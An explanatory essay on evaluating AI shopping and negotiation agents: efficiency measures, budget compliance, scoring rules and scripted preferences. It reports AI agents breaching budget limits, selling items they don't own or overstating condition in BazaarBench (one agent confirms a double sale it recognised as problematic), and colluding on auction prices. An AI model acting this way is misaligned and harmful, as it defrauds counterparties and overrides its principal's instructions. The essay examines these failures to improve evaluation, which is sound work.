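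Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute that the market's rules explain the efficiency. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from overpaying, because only she knows what the good is worth to her. They therefore see the no-loss limit as sensible trader behaviour that Gode and Sunder built into the programs. Without it, the random traders did not reach efficient outcomes. This matters for shopping agents, because a real marketplace won't stop an agent from paying more than an item is worth to its principal.

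Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices in the random markets never settled. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders. Two buyers who valued the good equally could therefore pay very different prices in a market that was 99% efficient. Sunder himself notes that efficiency measures a market's contribution to total welfare "but not its distribution across participants".

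In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) applied the idea to language models by keeping the agents the same and changing the rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome was three trades with a total surplus of 120. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each traded under five sets of rules, with ten markets per set and five periods per market.

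| Rules | How a trade happens | Efficiency | Buyers' share of realised surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed prices, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | Less than half |
| Double auction | Agents arrive in turn and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | Less than half |
| Posted offers | Sellers name fixed prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 83.7% |
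| Posted bids | Buyers name fixed prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | About half |

The most efficient market was not the best one for buyers. With posted offers, buyers collected roughly 67 of the 120 available. The call market wasted far less, but buyers collected less than 53 there. Posted bids were about as efficient as posted offers, yet buyers got only about 11. Whichever side named the prices tended to make them attractive to the other side, and so gave away most of the gain. A shopping agent could therefore look excellent in a posted-offer test only because the sellers' agents priced too low.

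The rules also changed which model scored best. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 100% of the surplus in the call market, the highest of the four, and 35.2% in the double auction, the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was last in the call market with 63.8% and second in the double auction with 81.4%. Chupilkin's software gave the models the same protection that the random traders had. It lowered any bid above a buyer's value and raised any ask below a seller's cost, so the results don't show whether the models would have avoided losses on their own.

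Good rules don't guarantee an efficient market, though. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers and did not block trades made at a loss. Over five rounds, average efficiency ranged from 79% to 91% with GPT-5.4 mini, from 58% to 83% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and from 36% to 67% with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and often never agreed on a price. Holding out for a better price can benefit a single trader, but when everyone does it, many principals get no deal.

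Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. Random programs reached about 99% efficiency in Gode and Sunder's markets, so even 91% is weak evidence of trading skill. But the two experiments used different values and costs, so a fair comparison would require running random traders in the same market as the language models.

### Efficiency when no money changes hands

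Some agents will compete for things that nobody sells, such as school places, so there is no surplus to add up, only each participant's ranking of the options. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets with five applicants and five places, presented as jobs, high schools or nursery schools. An outcome counted as efficient if no applicant could get a place they preferred without leaving another applicant with a less preferred one, regardless of what the employers and schools preferred.

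When applicants chose in random order from the places still available, at least 99% of outcomes were efficient in every condition. When the agents instead talked in randomly assigned pairs and made their own matches, no more than 46% were efficient in any condition. Agents that could choose whom to approach often did better, and with one of the five sets of preferences, 84% to 93% of GPT-5.2's outcomes were efficient.

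The efficiency of the random order is little evidence of how well an agent served any one applicant. Suppose two students both prefer school A to school B. The draw sends one to A and the other to B, and the outcome is efficient whoever wins. The student at B got her second choice even though her agent made no mistake. Because this procedure ignores the schools' priorities, a student and a school may also prefer each other to their assigned matches.

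Some matching procedures offer a better measure of how well an agent served its principal. When no applicant can gain by misstating her ranking, an evaluator can check whether the agent submitted her true one. Deferred acceptance, in which schools hold applications provisionally until the process ends, has this property. The models submitted true rankings 95% of the time under this procedure, compared with about 55% for human participants facing the same preferences. Another procedure, top trading cycles, lets applicants swap their priorities at different schools. Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted true rankings only about 70% to 90% of the time there, although false ones could not help the applicants it represented and might have left them with worse places.

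An agent may also serve its principal best by misreporting the principal's preferences. In a procedure once used to assign students to Boston's public schools, each school's acceptances are final at every step, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find her second choice already full. In the experiment, agents often misreported under these rules, and those that did tended to get places their principals preferred, partly at the expense of other applicants. Misreporting successfully was easier than it would be in practice, because every agent knew everyone's preferences.

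### The case for joint measures

Joint measures can still be useful, partly because most principals trade more than once. Someone who sells bikes as often as she buys them, and does equally well in both roles, gains an average of $23.50 a trade if the agents always discover the delivery option and $20 if they never do. A firm also needs its suppliers to come back, and they may not if its agent takes $46 of a $47 surplus. AgenticPay's tasks are all single deals, so they can't show whether generosity to a counterpart benefits the principal later.

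A principal can also benefit from an agent's skill at finding mutually beneficial terms. Zhu and colleagues had pairs of business students, and then pairs of identical models, negotiate a job offer with several terms. The 23 student pairs averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus. GPT-5 reached 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. When the researchers added steps that made each agent track the other side's preferences and plan its next move, Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3%. These figures look much better than AgenticPay's, but the two tests use different tasks, and Zhu and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't complete the exercise.

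Liang and Xu's results also suggest that the model's capability determined how much joint surplus the agents realised, while prompted patience mostly determined how they split it. A firm might therefore choose a model by its joint score and then adjust the model's instructions to win a larger share.

Finally, society has an interest in the joint welfare of buyers and sellers. If developers train agents only to win on price, agents on both sides may bargain harder without making anyone better off on average, and cause more deals to fail. Liu and colleagues say they focused on joint welfare to encourage agents that "create rather than redistribute value".

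GlobalScore is an odd measure of total gains, however. A first-round deal that gives the two sides $90 and $10 scores 48.8, while one that gives them $40 each scores 71.2, even though the second creates $20 less. The sum of the gains would be a better measure of the total. The Nash product also favors equal splits, which a regulator might want but a buyer may never have asked her agent to pursue. Researchers could let readers choose their own measure by publishing each side's gain in dollars next to the largest joint surplus. A buyer could then look up her own gain, and a regulator could add up the two.

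## Did the agent keep to its instructions?

A buyer can gain from a deal she told her agent not to make, as with the $75 bike bought on a $70 budget. Surplus doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator has to check constraints separately.

### Hard limits, wishes and unstated limits

A hard limit is one the principal wants kept no matter what else is offered, such as a budget, a seller's price floor or a required feature. Magentic Marketplace treats every requested feature as a hard limit, because a purchase that lacks one has no value under its formula. A soft wish is something the principal would trade away, as when she prefers a blue bike but would take a red one for $10 less.

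Ordinary instructions often blur the line between a target and a hard limit. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the buyer of a road bike listed at $800 has a budget of $720 and "can stretch to $750". Failing every price above $720 would penalize the agent for using permission it had, while checking only the $750 limit would give it no credit for staying under $720. One solution is to deduct a few points for each dollar above $720 and fail any price above $750.

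Principals also leave limits unstated. In another version of the same task, only the user knows the figures, and the prompt tells the agent to get the user's guidance before committing. If the agent guesses and overspends, its mistake was not asking about a limit it hadn't been shown. People also leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention, such as not paying more than the list price. An agent can't ask about all of these, so the evaluator has to decide which ones any reasonable shopper would take for granted.

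### Scoring a purchase that is $5 over budget

An evaluator can mark any breach as a failure, subtract a penalty from the surplus, or count the surplus only if the deal stayed within the limits (a gate). The table applies these rules to the buyer who has a $70 budget and values the bike at $100. The third column shows the purchase that went $5 over budget.

| Scoring rule | No deal | Pays $75 | Pays $95 |
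|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Surplus minus $1 per dollar over budget | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| Surplus minus $30 for any breach | $0 | −$5 | −$25 |
| Gate | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying $75 scores better than no deal under the per-dollar penalty, worse under the flat penalty and the same under the gate. Pass-or-fail scoring also ranks it below no deal, and doesn't count the bike she got.

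The right verdict depends on why she set the limit. Being $5 short could do her far more than $5 of harm if she needs the rest of her money for rent, but if $70 was just a round number, she may be delighted with the purchase. To set a penalty, the evaluator has to decide how much a breach matters, and the principal has rarely said. The gate avoids that problem, but it treats a $5 breach like a $25 one. It also gives an agent whose seller won't go below $75 no reason to walk away, since buying and walking away both score zero. An evaluator who uses a gate should also report the breach rate.

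Penalties can change which model looks best. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score a buyer's agent by the share it wins of the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. No deal scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. An agent that usually wins 40% of the gap needs two and a half deals to make up for one such offer.

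In the reported results, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 won 23.9% of the gap on the deals it closed, compared with 16.8% for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It would still lead if failed deals counted as zero. But it offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations, compared with 2.3% for the larger model. Its final score was 0.01, and the larger model's was 0.11. Formatting errors also lose a full point, so they probably explain part of the drop.

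A breach rate can be hard to interpret when one penalty covers different kinds of breach. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that training cut a seller's rate of instruction violations from 43.3% to 1.3%. That rate counts unreadable output and breaches of the market's matching rules along with prices below cost, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have lost its principal money. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording prices worse than the agent's own limit as critical violations and listing procedural errors separately.

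*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* also tracks below-cost pricing separately. The seller learned to obey its price floor before it learned to bargain. Over the first 12 training steps, its rate of pricing below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%, while its share of the available surplus on closed deals stayed at around 5%.

A developer can also enforce a limit in software. In the procurement system described in *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a separate program checks every action the language model proposes before sending it, and keeps records so that price caps can be audited. This protects the principal better than scoring does. But a test that counts only completed purchases would then measure the program's reliability and reveal little about the model's, so evaluators would also need to count blocked attempts.

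### Over-budget purchases in "The Automated but Risky Game"

*The Automated but Risky Game* (A2A-NT) scores agents pass or fail on whether they kept to budgets and price floors. GPT-4o estimated wholesale costs for 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and the main experiment used 50 of them. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The prompts told buyers not to exceed their budget "under any circumstances" and told sellers not to go below wholesale.

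Each buyer model negotiated for each product under five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale price, and 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford was below the seller's cost, so the right result was no deal because any deal would break at least one side's limit.

| Model | Over budget as buyer | Below cost as seller |
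|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate how often agents overspend for people with little money, because two-fifths of the cases had budgets at or above the retail price, where no model went over budget. Across the three tighter budgets, Qwen2.5-7B's rate works out at almost 20%. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the model's rate as 18.7% at the middle budget and 20.2% at a low one.

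The rates also don't measure the size of a breach. Gilbert + Tobin cite an agent that paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget, which counts the same as paying $501.

Better negotiators did not always follow their instructions more closely. As a buyer, o3 won the largest discounts but went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Across six of the models, however, better negotiators tended to score lower on an index combining four kinds of anomaly (correlation −0.67).

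Some of the other anomalies broke no numerical limit. With generous budgets, several weaker models paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked for it. Some buyers, most often Qwen2.5-7B, kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named a final price. Buyers also won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price needs a discount to buy at all. But a principal who states a generous budget may pay more as a result, because the agent may stop bargaining once the price is affordable.

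No one appears to have rerun A2A-NT with newer models. In the closest later test, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran 512 negotiations per model and counted every offer above the budget, including offers that didn't lead to a deal. The table shows the rates for models tested both with and without extended reasoning before each reply.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00% | 0.78% |
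| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00% | 1.56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.20% | 0.39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78% | 9.77% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 25.39% |

Reasoning reduced breaches in all five. But zero breaches in 512 negotiations is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 200.

### BazaarBench: checking claims against records

A completed sale may still be improper. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace in which agents both buy and sell. The platform marks a sale as complete when both sides confirm it, but their confirmation doesn't prove that the buyer received the promised item. The simulator therefore keeps its own records of who owns each item, what condition it was in when it entered the market, and who has already agreed to buy it. The evaluators compare these records with the agents' claims.

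The experiment began with three markets, which ran for 30 simulated days. Each had 100 agents, all running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. Each market was then copied, and 20 of the agents in each copy were switched to one of five models: those three, GPT-5.4 or GPT-OSS-120B. Each copy ran for seven more days under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or instructions to exploit other traders. Combining the three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations.

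Wang and colleagues look for six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a sale too early
- mishandling personal information or moving a deal off the platform
- making false claims about reputation

They also record how far each failure got, from an idea in the agent's reasoning to a completed result. A blocked attempt still counts as an attempt, so a disobedient agent doesn't look obedient just because the platform's enforcement is good.

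In the deadline condition, buyers were also told to pay no more than 80% of a typical price for the type of product. GPT-5.4 met that limit in 99.6% of its purchases, up from 72.1% without the instruction. The rate was 98.1% for GPT-5.5 and 95.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 81.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-OSS-120B barely improved, from 72.6% to 76.9%, although it had almost never exceeded its budget in the simpler test by Liu, Chen and colleagues. An agent that obeys a dollar limit on one product may not obey a percentage limit that competes with many other instructions.

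The main result, shown in the table, is the share of the tested agent's deals as a seller that the platform marked as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
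| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Completion rates barely changed with the agents' instructions. The platform marked 86% of all the tested agents' deals as complete under ordinary instructions and 83% under instructions to exploit others.

Under ordinary instructions, most of the defective sales involved an item that had already gone to another buyer. One GPT-5.5 agent promised the same tablet to two people, noted "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", and confirmed both sales anyway. The platform's design may have contributed, because sellers could see their accepted deals but no field marked an item as already promised or sold.

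In the simulation, agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when instructed to exploit others. About $9 of the extra $13 came from selling things the agents had never held. A score based only on earnings would therefore rate the exploitative agents higher, and a developer who trained agents on that score would reward fraud.

The size of the increase in earnings is less certain than the rise in defective sales. Wang and colleagues left out items whose recorded cost was more than ten times the sale price, and without that rule the difference in earnings could be due to chance. They also recalculated earnings assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice any defect and refuse it. Weekly earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so almost all of the advantage disappeared.

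### Should harm to others lower the score?

One argument for including harm to others in the principal's score is that it often hurts the principal too. A cheated buyer may demand a refund, leave a bad rating or sue. When goods found defective on inspection were refused, GPT-5.4 earned an average of $21.95 under ordinary instructions but only $6.85 under instructions to exploit others. Most principals also wouldn't want their agents to commit fraud, even if they never thought to forbid it. And developers tend to train agents on whatever number evaluators report, so they can easily neglect harms that number leaves out.

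A score that combines the principal's gains with harm to others can hide what happened. A low result might mean that the agent cheated a stranger or missed a bargain, and a large enough profit could cancel out a fraud. The evaluator would also have to separate wrongdoing from ordinary bargaining, since every dollar off the price costs the seller a dollar. Some principals also want the harm. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes agents that colluded in a simulated auction for mutual gain. The agents may have served their principals very well at everyone else's expense, and a score for service to the principal should be able to show that.

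It is better for the score to include costs the principal later bears, such as refunds and lost future sales, and to report harm to others separately. A regulator or platform can then use the harm measure to reject an agent that defrauds people, however much it earns.

### Repeated runs and automated judges

A low breach rate can still be too high for an agent that trades often. In A2A-NT, o3 went over budget in an average of 2.73% of purchases. At that rate, if each purchase is independent, an agent has about a 50% chance of going over budget at least once in 25 purchases. Evaluators should therefore report how often an agent gets through a whole series of tasks without a breach.

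Agents also don't always make the same choice twice. When Wang and colleagues repeated 1,000 decisions per model with identical prompts and market conditions, 4% to 8% of the actions changed, depending on the model and market. The tested agents averaged about 63 model calls each over the seven days, so a rerun would probably differ in several places, and one early change could affect many later trades. But each of the 45 continuations ran only once. The published error margins reflect differences among the 20 tested agents and don't measure how much results would vary between runs.

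Errors by automated judges add to the uncertainty. In A2A-NT, GPT-4o reads the conversation to decide whether the buyer has accepted and what the price is, and the paper gives no error rate for either task. GPT-4o-mini's over-budget rate of 0.36% comes to about eight purchases in 2,250 negotiations, so a similar number of misread messages could double the rate or reduce it to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues lower this risk by making agents state each offer in a fixed format that software can read.

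BazaarBench uses records to confirm false listings and double promises, and a GPT-5 judge mainly for failures that depend on what agents wrote. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 188 of 200 sampled cases. In at least six of the other 12, the judge had missed a failure or understated its extent. The judge could also see which model and instructions it was grading, which may have biased its verdicts. The auction post has a more obvious conflict of interest, since o3 graded every game for illegal conduct, including the games o3 played.

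## What is assumed when the principal's preferences are scripted?

Most of the scores so far depend on numbers that an experimenter made up, such as the $100 that the bike is worth to its buyer. The practice comes from laboratory markets with human traders. Vernon Smith (1976) called the idea behind it induced value theory in *Experimental economics*. Suppose an experimenter promises a student $10 for every token she buys. If she buys one for $6, she keeps the $4 difference. The experimenter doesn't need to ask what a token is worth to her, because the promise makes it worth $10.

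The method depends on that promise. Smith later wrote that a subject who couldn't claim the money would have no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no right to the company's earnings. A language model is in much the same position, because the prompt states a value but the model earns nothing whatever it does.

### Smith's conditions, applied to a language model

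In 1982 Smith listed the conditions under which payment gives an experimenter control over what subjects want. Healy summarises them in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of university lecture slides.

| Condition | What it means for a paid person | Does it hold for an unpaid model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | She always prefers more money to less | No, though the prompt can tell the model to maximise a number |
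| Saliency | Her pay depends on her actions, and she understands how | Partly. The score depends on the model's actions, but the model receives nothing |
| Dominance | The pay outweighs effort and any other motive | Doubtful |
| Privacy | She sees only her own payoffs | Yes, if the experimenter keeps each side's numbers out of the other's prompt |
| Parallelism | Results from the laboratory also hold outside it | Unknown without a comparison |

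Dominance is doubtful because models have tendencies of their own. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gave models travel choices and calculated how much each was in effect willing to pay for particular features. These amounts differed between models and could change a lot with the information in the prompt. A model told to care only about price may therefore still favor a room with a view.

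Offering a model something it seems to want doesn't solve the problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or lives saved in two countries. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Their choices were consistent enough that a fitted ranking predicted new ones with 94% accuracy. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the model was instead urged to do well, judges preferred its work 76.8% of the time. These results come from writing tasks, but they suggest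 that instructions can serve some of the same function for models as payment does for people.

The missing payment matters less for a test of representation than it would have for Smith's experiments. Smith's subjects traded for themselves, so he had to pay them to make the assigned values their own. An agent trades for its principal and only has to act on the principal's values. Other tendencies that led a subject to overpay would have spoiled Smith's experiment, but an evaluator of agents wants to detect them.

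Scripting the principal's preferences is a bigger problem. Smith's student went home with $4, so her gain was real. In a simulation nobody gains anything, and if real people's preferences are unlike the scripted ones, the score doesn't measure how well the agent would serve them.

### What the experimenter gets in return

Scripting the principal's preferences gives the experimenter a known right answer. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in earlier experiments. People bid too much in these auctions, while most of the models that departed from the best strategy bid too little. Researchers can identify these errors only because the bidders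 had assigned values, since a low bid could otherwise reflect a low valuation.

Scripting preferences also makes a test repeatable. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) draws each of three bidders' values at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 49, and anyone with the random seed and the prompt template can recreate the auction. The model may still answer differently the second time, but the researcher knows that the principal's preferences haven't changed.

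An experimenter can build a market in which software can calculate the best outcome. Bansal and colleagues generated the customers in Magentic Marketplace so that no customer's order was contained in another's, which meant an offer tailored to one customer couldn't satisfy another by accident. The researchers could also test false advertising and hidden commands without costing real diners money.

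### Do people know what things are worth to them?

A script gives the principal a value for each item before the agent starts work. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people's values can depend on how someone asks for them. They offered 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
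- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and usually adjust it downward by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

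The students only imagined playing the bets, but the effect also appeared with real money. In a smaller experiment, 14 men played the bets for cash after long instructions and several chances to change their minds. They still reversed their preference in about 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet.

The effect also occurs without gambling. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time. A shopping agent faces a similar trade-off when it weighs a lower price against a longer wait. If it asks its principal to price each offer, it may buy the one she would have rejected if choosing between them directly.

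Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially for important, complex or unfamiliar decisions such as buying a home or a car. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address 13 possible objections to the evidence for preference reversals, and the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who buys the same printer paper every month may therefore have a fairly settled price for it, and a script that assigns her a price is more plausible than one that does so for someone buying her first bike.

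The meaning of "constructed" is also disputed. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, argues that preferences are always constructed if the word means only that they change with context. Such preferences can still be a good guide for an agent, as when a shopper wants soup in winter and salad in summer.

Even a settled value may depend on whether the person is buying or selling. When selling the riskier bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic's students asked an average of $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In another experiment, students stated the most they would pay to play such bets, and their prices averaged 4 cents below what the bets were worth. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the sellers' bets had prizes of up to $40 and the buyers' prizes stopped at $10. But the difference still matters in a scripted market where the same agent buys and sells. A cyclist who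 would pay up to $100 for a used bike might refuse $130 for an identical one she owns, and a script with one value per item can't represent her.

### When a principal's choices conflict

A scripted principal also has complete and stable preferences. She can rank any two options, and her ranking doesn't change while the agent is shopping. A real principal might tell her agent on Monday to buy a plain commuter bike, then choose a red racing bike in the shop on Saturday.

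In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare in such cases without guessing which choice reflects her true preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the cyclist sometimes picks the commuter bike and sometimes the racer, but never a rusty bike when either of the others is available. By this rule, an agent that buys the rusty bike has served her badly, but the other two are unranked.

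The rule requires separating features of the item from circumstances of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel do this by asking what changes when someone else does the choosing. They have a government planner in mind, but a shopping agent is in the same position. A red car is red whoever picks it, so an agent can ask which color its principal would choose. The order of a list and the day of the decision are circumstances of the choice, and if her choices depend on them, they give the agent conflicting guidance.

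Some people would trust Monday's instruction because she gave it outside the shop, where she wasn't tempted, and others would trust Saturday's choice because only then could she appreciate the racer. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices alone can't settle this, so they accept the ambiguity. A benchmark built on their rule would leave some pairs of agents unranked, which is a problem for a leaderboard.

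Another approach is to treat some of the principal's choices as mistakes and reconstruct the consistent preferences she would have without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a perfectly rational person hidden inside the real one, which is psychologically implausible. Bernheim and Rangel largely escape the objection because they work from choices and make no claim about the objectives behind them. But they let an analyst discard choices made under confusion or manipulation, and the analyst has to decide which those are. If the analyst is the agent's developer, it could discard the choices that make its product look bad.

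Another problem, which Thoma (2026) raises in *The precision fallacy*, is that economic models give people precise attitudes when their actual attitudes are often fuzzy. A buyer may know that she would happily pay $80 for a bike and would never pay $120, but have no settled view about the prices in between. If an experimenter sets her maximum at $100, an agent that pays $95 is scored as serving her and one that pays $105 as failing her, even though she might not see much difference between the two prices.

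*AcCoRD* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions in a simulated store with over a million products. Some of its shoppers first ask for something that isn't available and then fall back on a second choice. Others have "triggered" preferences for niche options they are unlikely to think of on their own. But the researchers derive each shopper's preferences from a particular product that satisfies them, so a right answer exists from the start even if the shopper changes her mind during the conversation.

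### Pricing features and adding them up

To score a deal with several terms, an experimenter needs a common unit, usually dollars. Suppose two agents buy the same desk, which is worth $120 to the principal. One pays $80 with delivery in 10 days, and the other pays $90 with delivery in 2 days. Each deal's score is the desk's value minus the price and the dollar cost of waiting.

| Cost of each day's delay | $80, 10 days | $90, 2 days | Better agent |
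|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $30 | $28 | The cheaper one |
| $1.25 | $27.50 | $27.50 | Tie |
| $2 | $20 | $26 | The faster one |

The agents behave the same way in each row. The ranking depends only on whether a day's delay costs the principal more or less than $1.25, and few people could say which is true for them.

Asking people more carefully might not settle it, because the answer can depend on the form of the question. Slovic describes a study in which people compared two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that program. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked it. The more important feature tends to count for more when people choose than when they match options this way. A shopper who cares most about speed could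 therefore appear to value avoiding a day's wait at $2 when she picks between two desks, but at $1 when she states what discount would make up for the wait.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, calculates the price change that would affect a model's choice as much as a seller's cue does. It calls the result a "prompt-conditional price equivalent" rather than willingness to pay. The dollar weights in a scripted preference call for the same caution, because they describe a person only under the conditions that produced them.

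A further assumption is that the values of different features can be added together. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of negotiation, draws a random weight for each feature of a car deal and tells the agent to maximise the weighted sum. One sample seller wants a higher price, later delivery and blue paint. Random weights are a fair way to test whether an agent can pursue the goals it is given, but a weighted sum assumes that the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others. In practice, a roof rack is worth nothing to a buyer if it doesn't fit the car, and a charger is worth more with a phone that needs one.

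Magentic Marketplace treats a purchase as worthless if it lacks any one requirement, rather than adding up the values of its features, so it can score a reasonable compromise as a loss. In the flautas example, the customer valued the meal at $22 with live music, but the $9 order without music counted as a $9 loss. If music were an ordinary feature worth 50 cents to her, that order would have gained her $12.50, more than the $12 she gained from the $10 order with music. If music were worth $3, the $10 order would still be better, but the $9 order would have gained her $10.

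### How one parameter sets the weight of bargaining

Bansal and colleagues needed a multiplier above 1 so that good decisions would produce a gain. Their choice of 2 is a convenient convention, not an estimate of what people would pay for dinner.

Suppose an item costs $10 on average, and a customer has ten separate chances to buy one. Agent A succeeds every time but pays $12. Agent B pays $9 but fails to buy one three times.

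| | Value is 2 × the average price | Value is 1.2 × the average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one purchase at $9 | $11 | $3 |
| Gain from one purchase at $12 | $8 | $0 |
| Agent A: ten purchases at $12 | $80 | $0 |
| Agent B: seven purchases at $9 | $77 | $21 |

Paying $9 instead of $12 saves $3 whatever the multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, that saving is small next to the gain from buying at all, so the score depends mostly on whether agents complete suitable purchases. With a multiplier of 1.2, overpaying by $3 eliminates the entire gain. Agent A scores higher at 2 and Agent B at 1.2, with the ranking reversing at 1.9.

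The multiplier also determines how heavily mistakes count. A $9 purchase that lacks a required feature loses $9 under either version. One good purchase at $9 more than makes up for that loss when the multiplier is 2, but it takes three when the multiplier is 1.2.

### Market-Bench's scripted customers

Scripted wants also affect the scores of agents that work for sellers, even though a seller's profit is easy to measure in dollars. In Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, 20 models run competing shops. They bid for stock at auction, set retail prices and write slogans. Their customers are software, in a fixed mix of four types:

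| Customer type | Share of customers | Sensitivity to slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 40% | 0.2 |
| Ethical | 30% | 0.8 |
| Hype | 20% | 0.9 |
| Quality | 10% | 0.5 |

A customer's type affects only which shops she notices. The simulator compares each shop's slogan with a text describing her type, and a closer match makes the shop more likely to be on her list. She then buys from the cheapest shop on the list that has the item. An ethical customer attracted by a green slogan will still buy elsewhere to save a dollar, so no shop can charge more for ethical or well-made goods. An agent that tried to would lose sales in the simulation, even if the strategy would succeed with real customers.

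Slogans probably have little effect. Under the default settings, each customer's list includes 12 of the 20 shops. The models' average slogan matches ranged only from 0.639 to 0.691, and by the paper's formula that gap raises a shop's weight in the draw by about 5%, even with hype customers. As this small effect would suggest, slogan match was only weakly related to profit (a rank correlation of 0.16). Profit went mainly to models that won enough stock to meet demand. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most, averaging $36,589, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at $26,104 and o3 at $13,368. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier.

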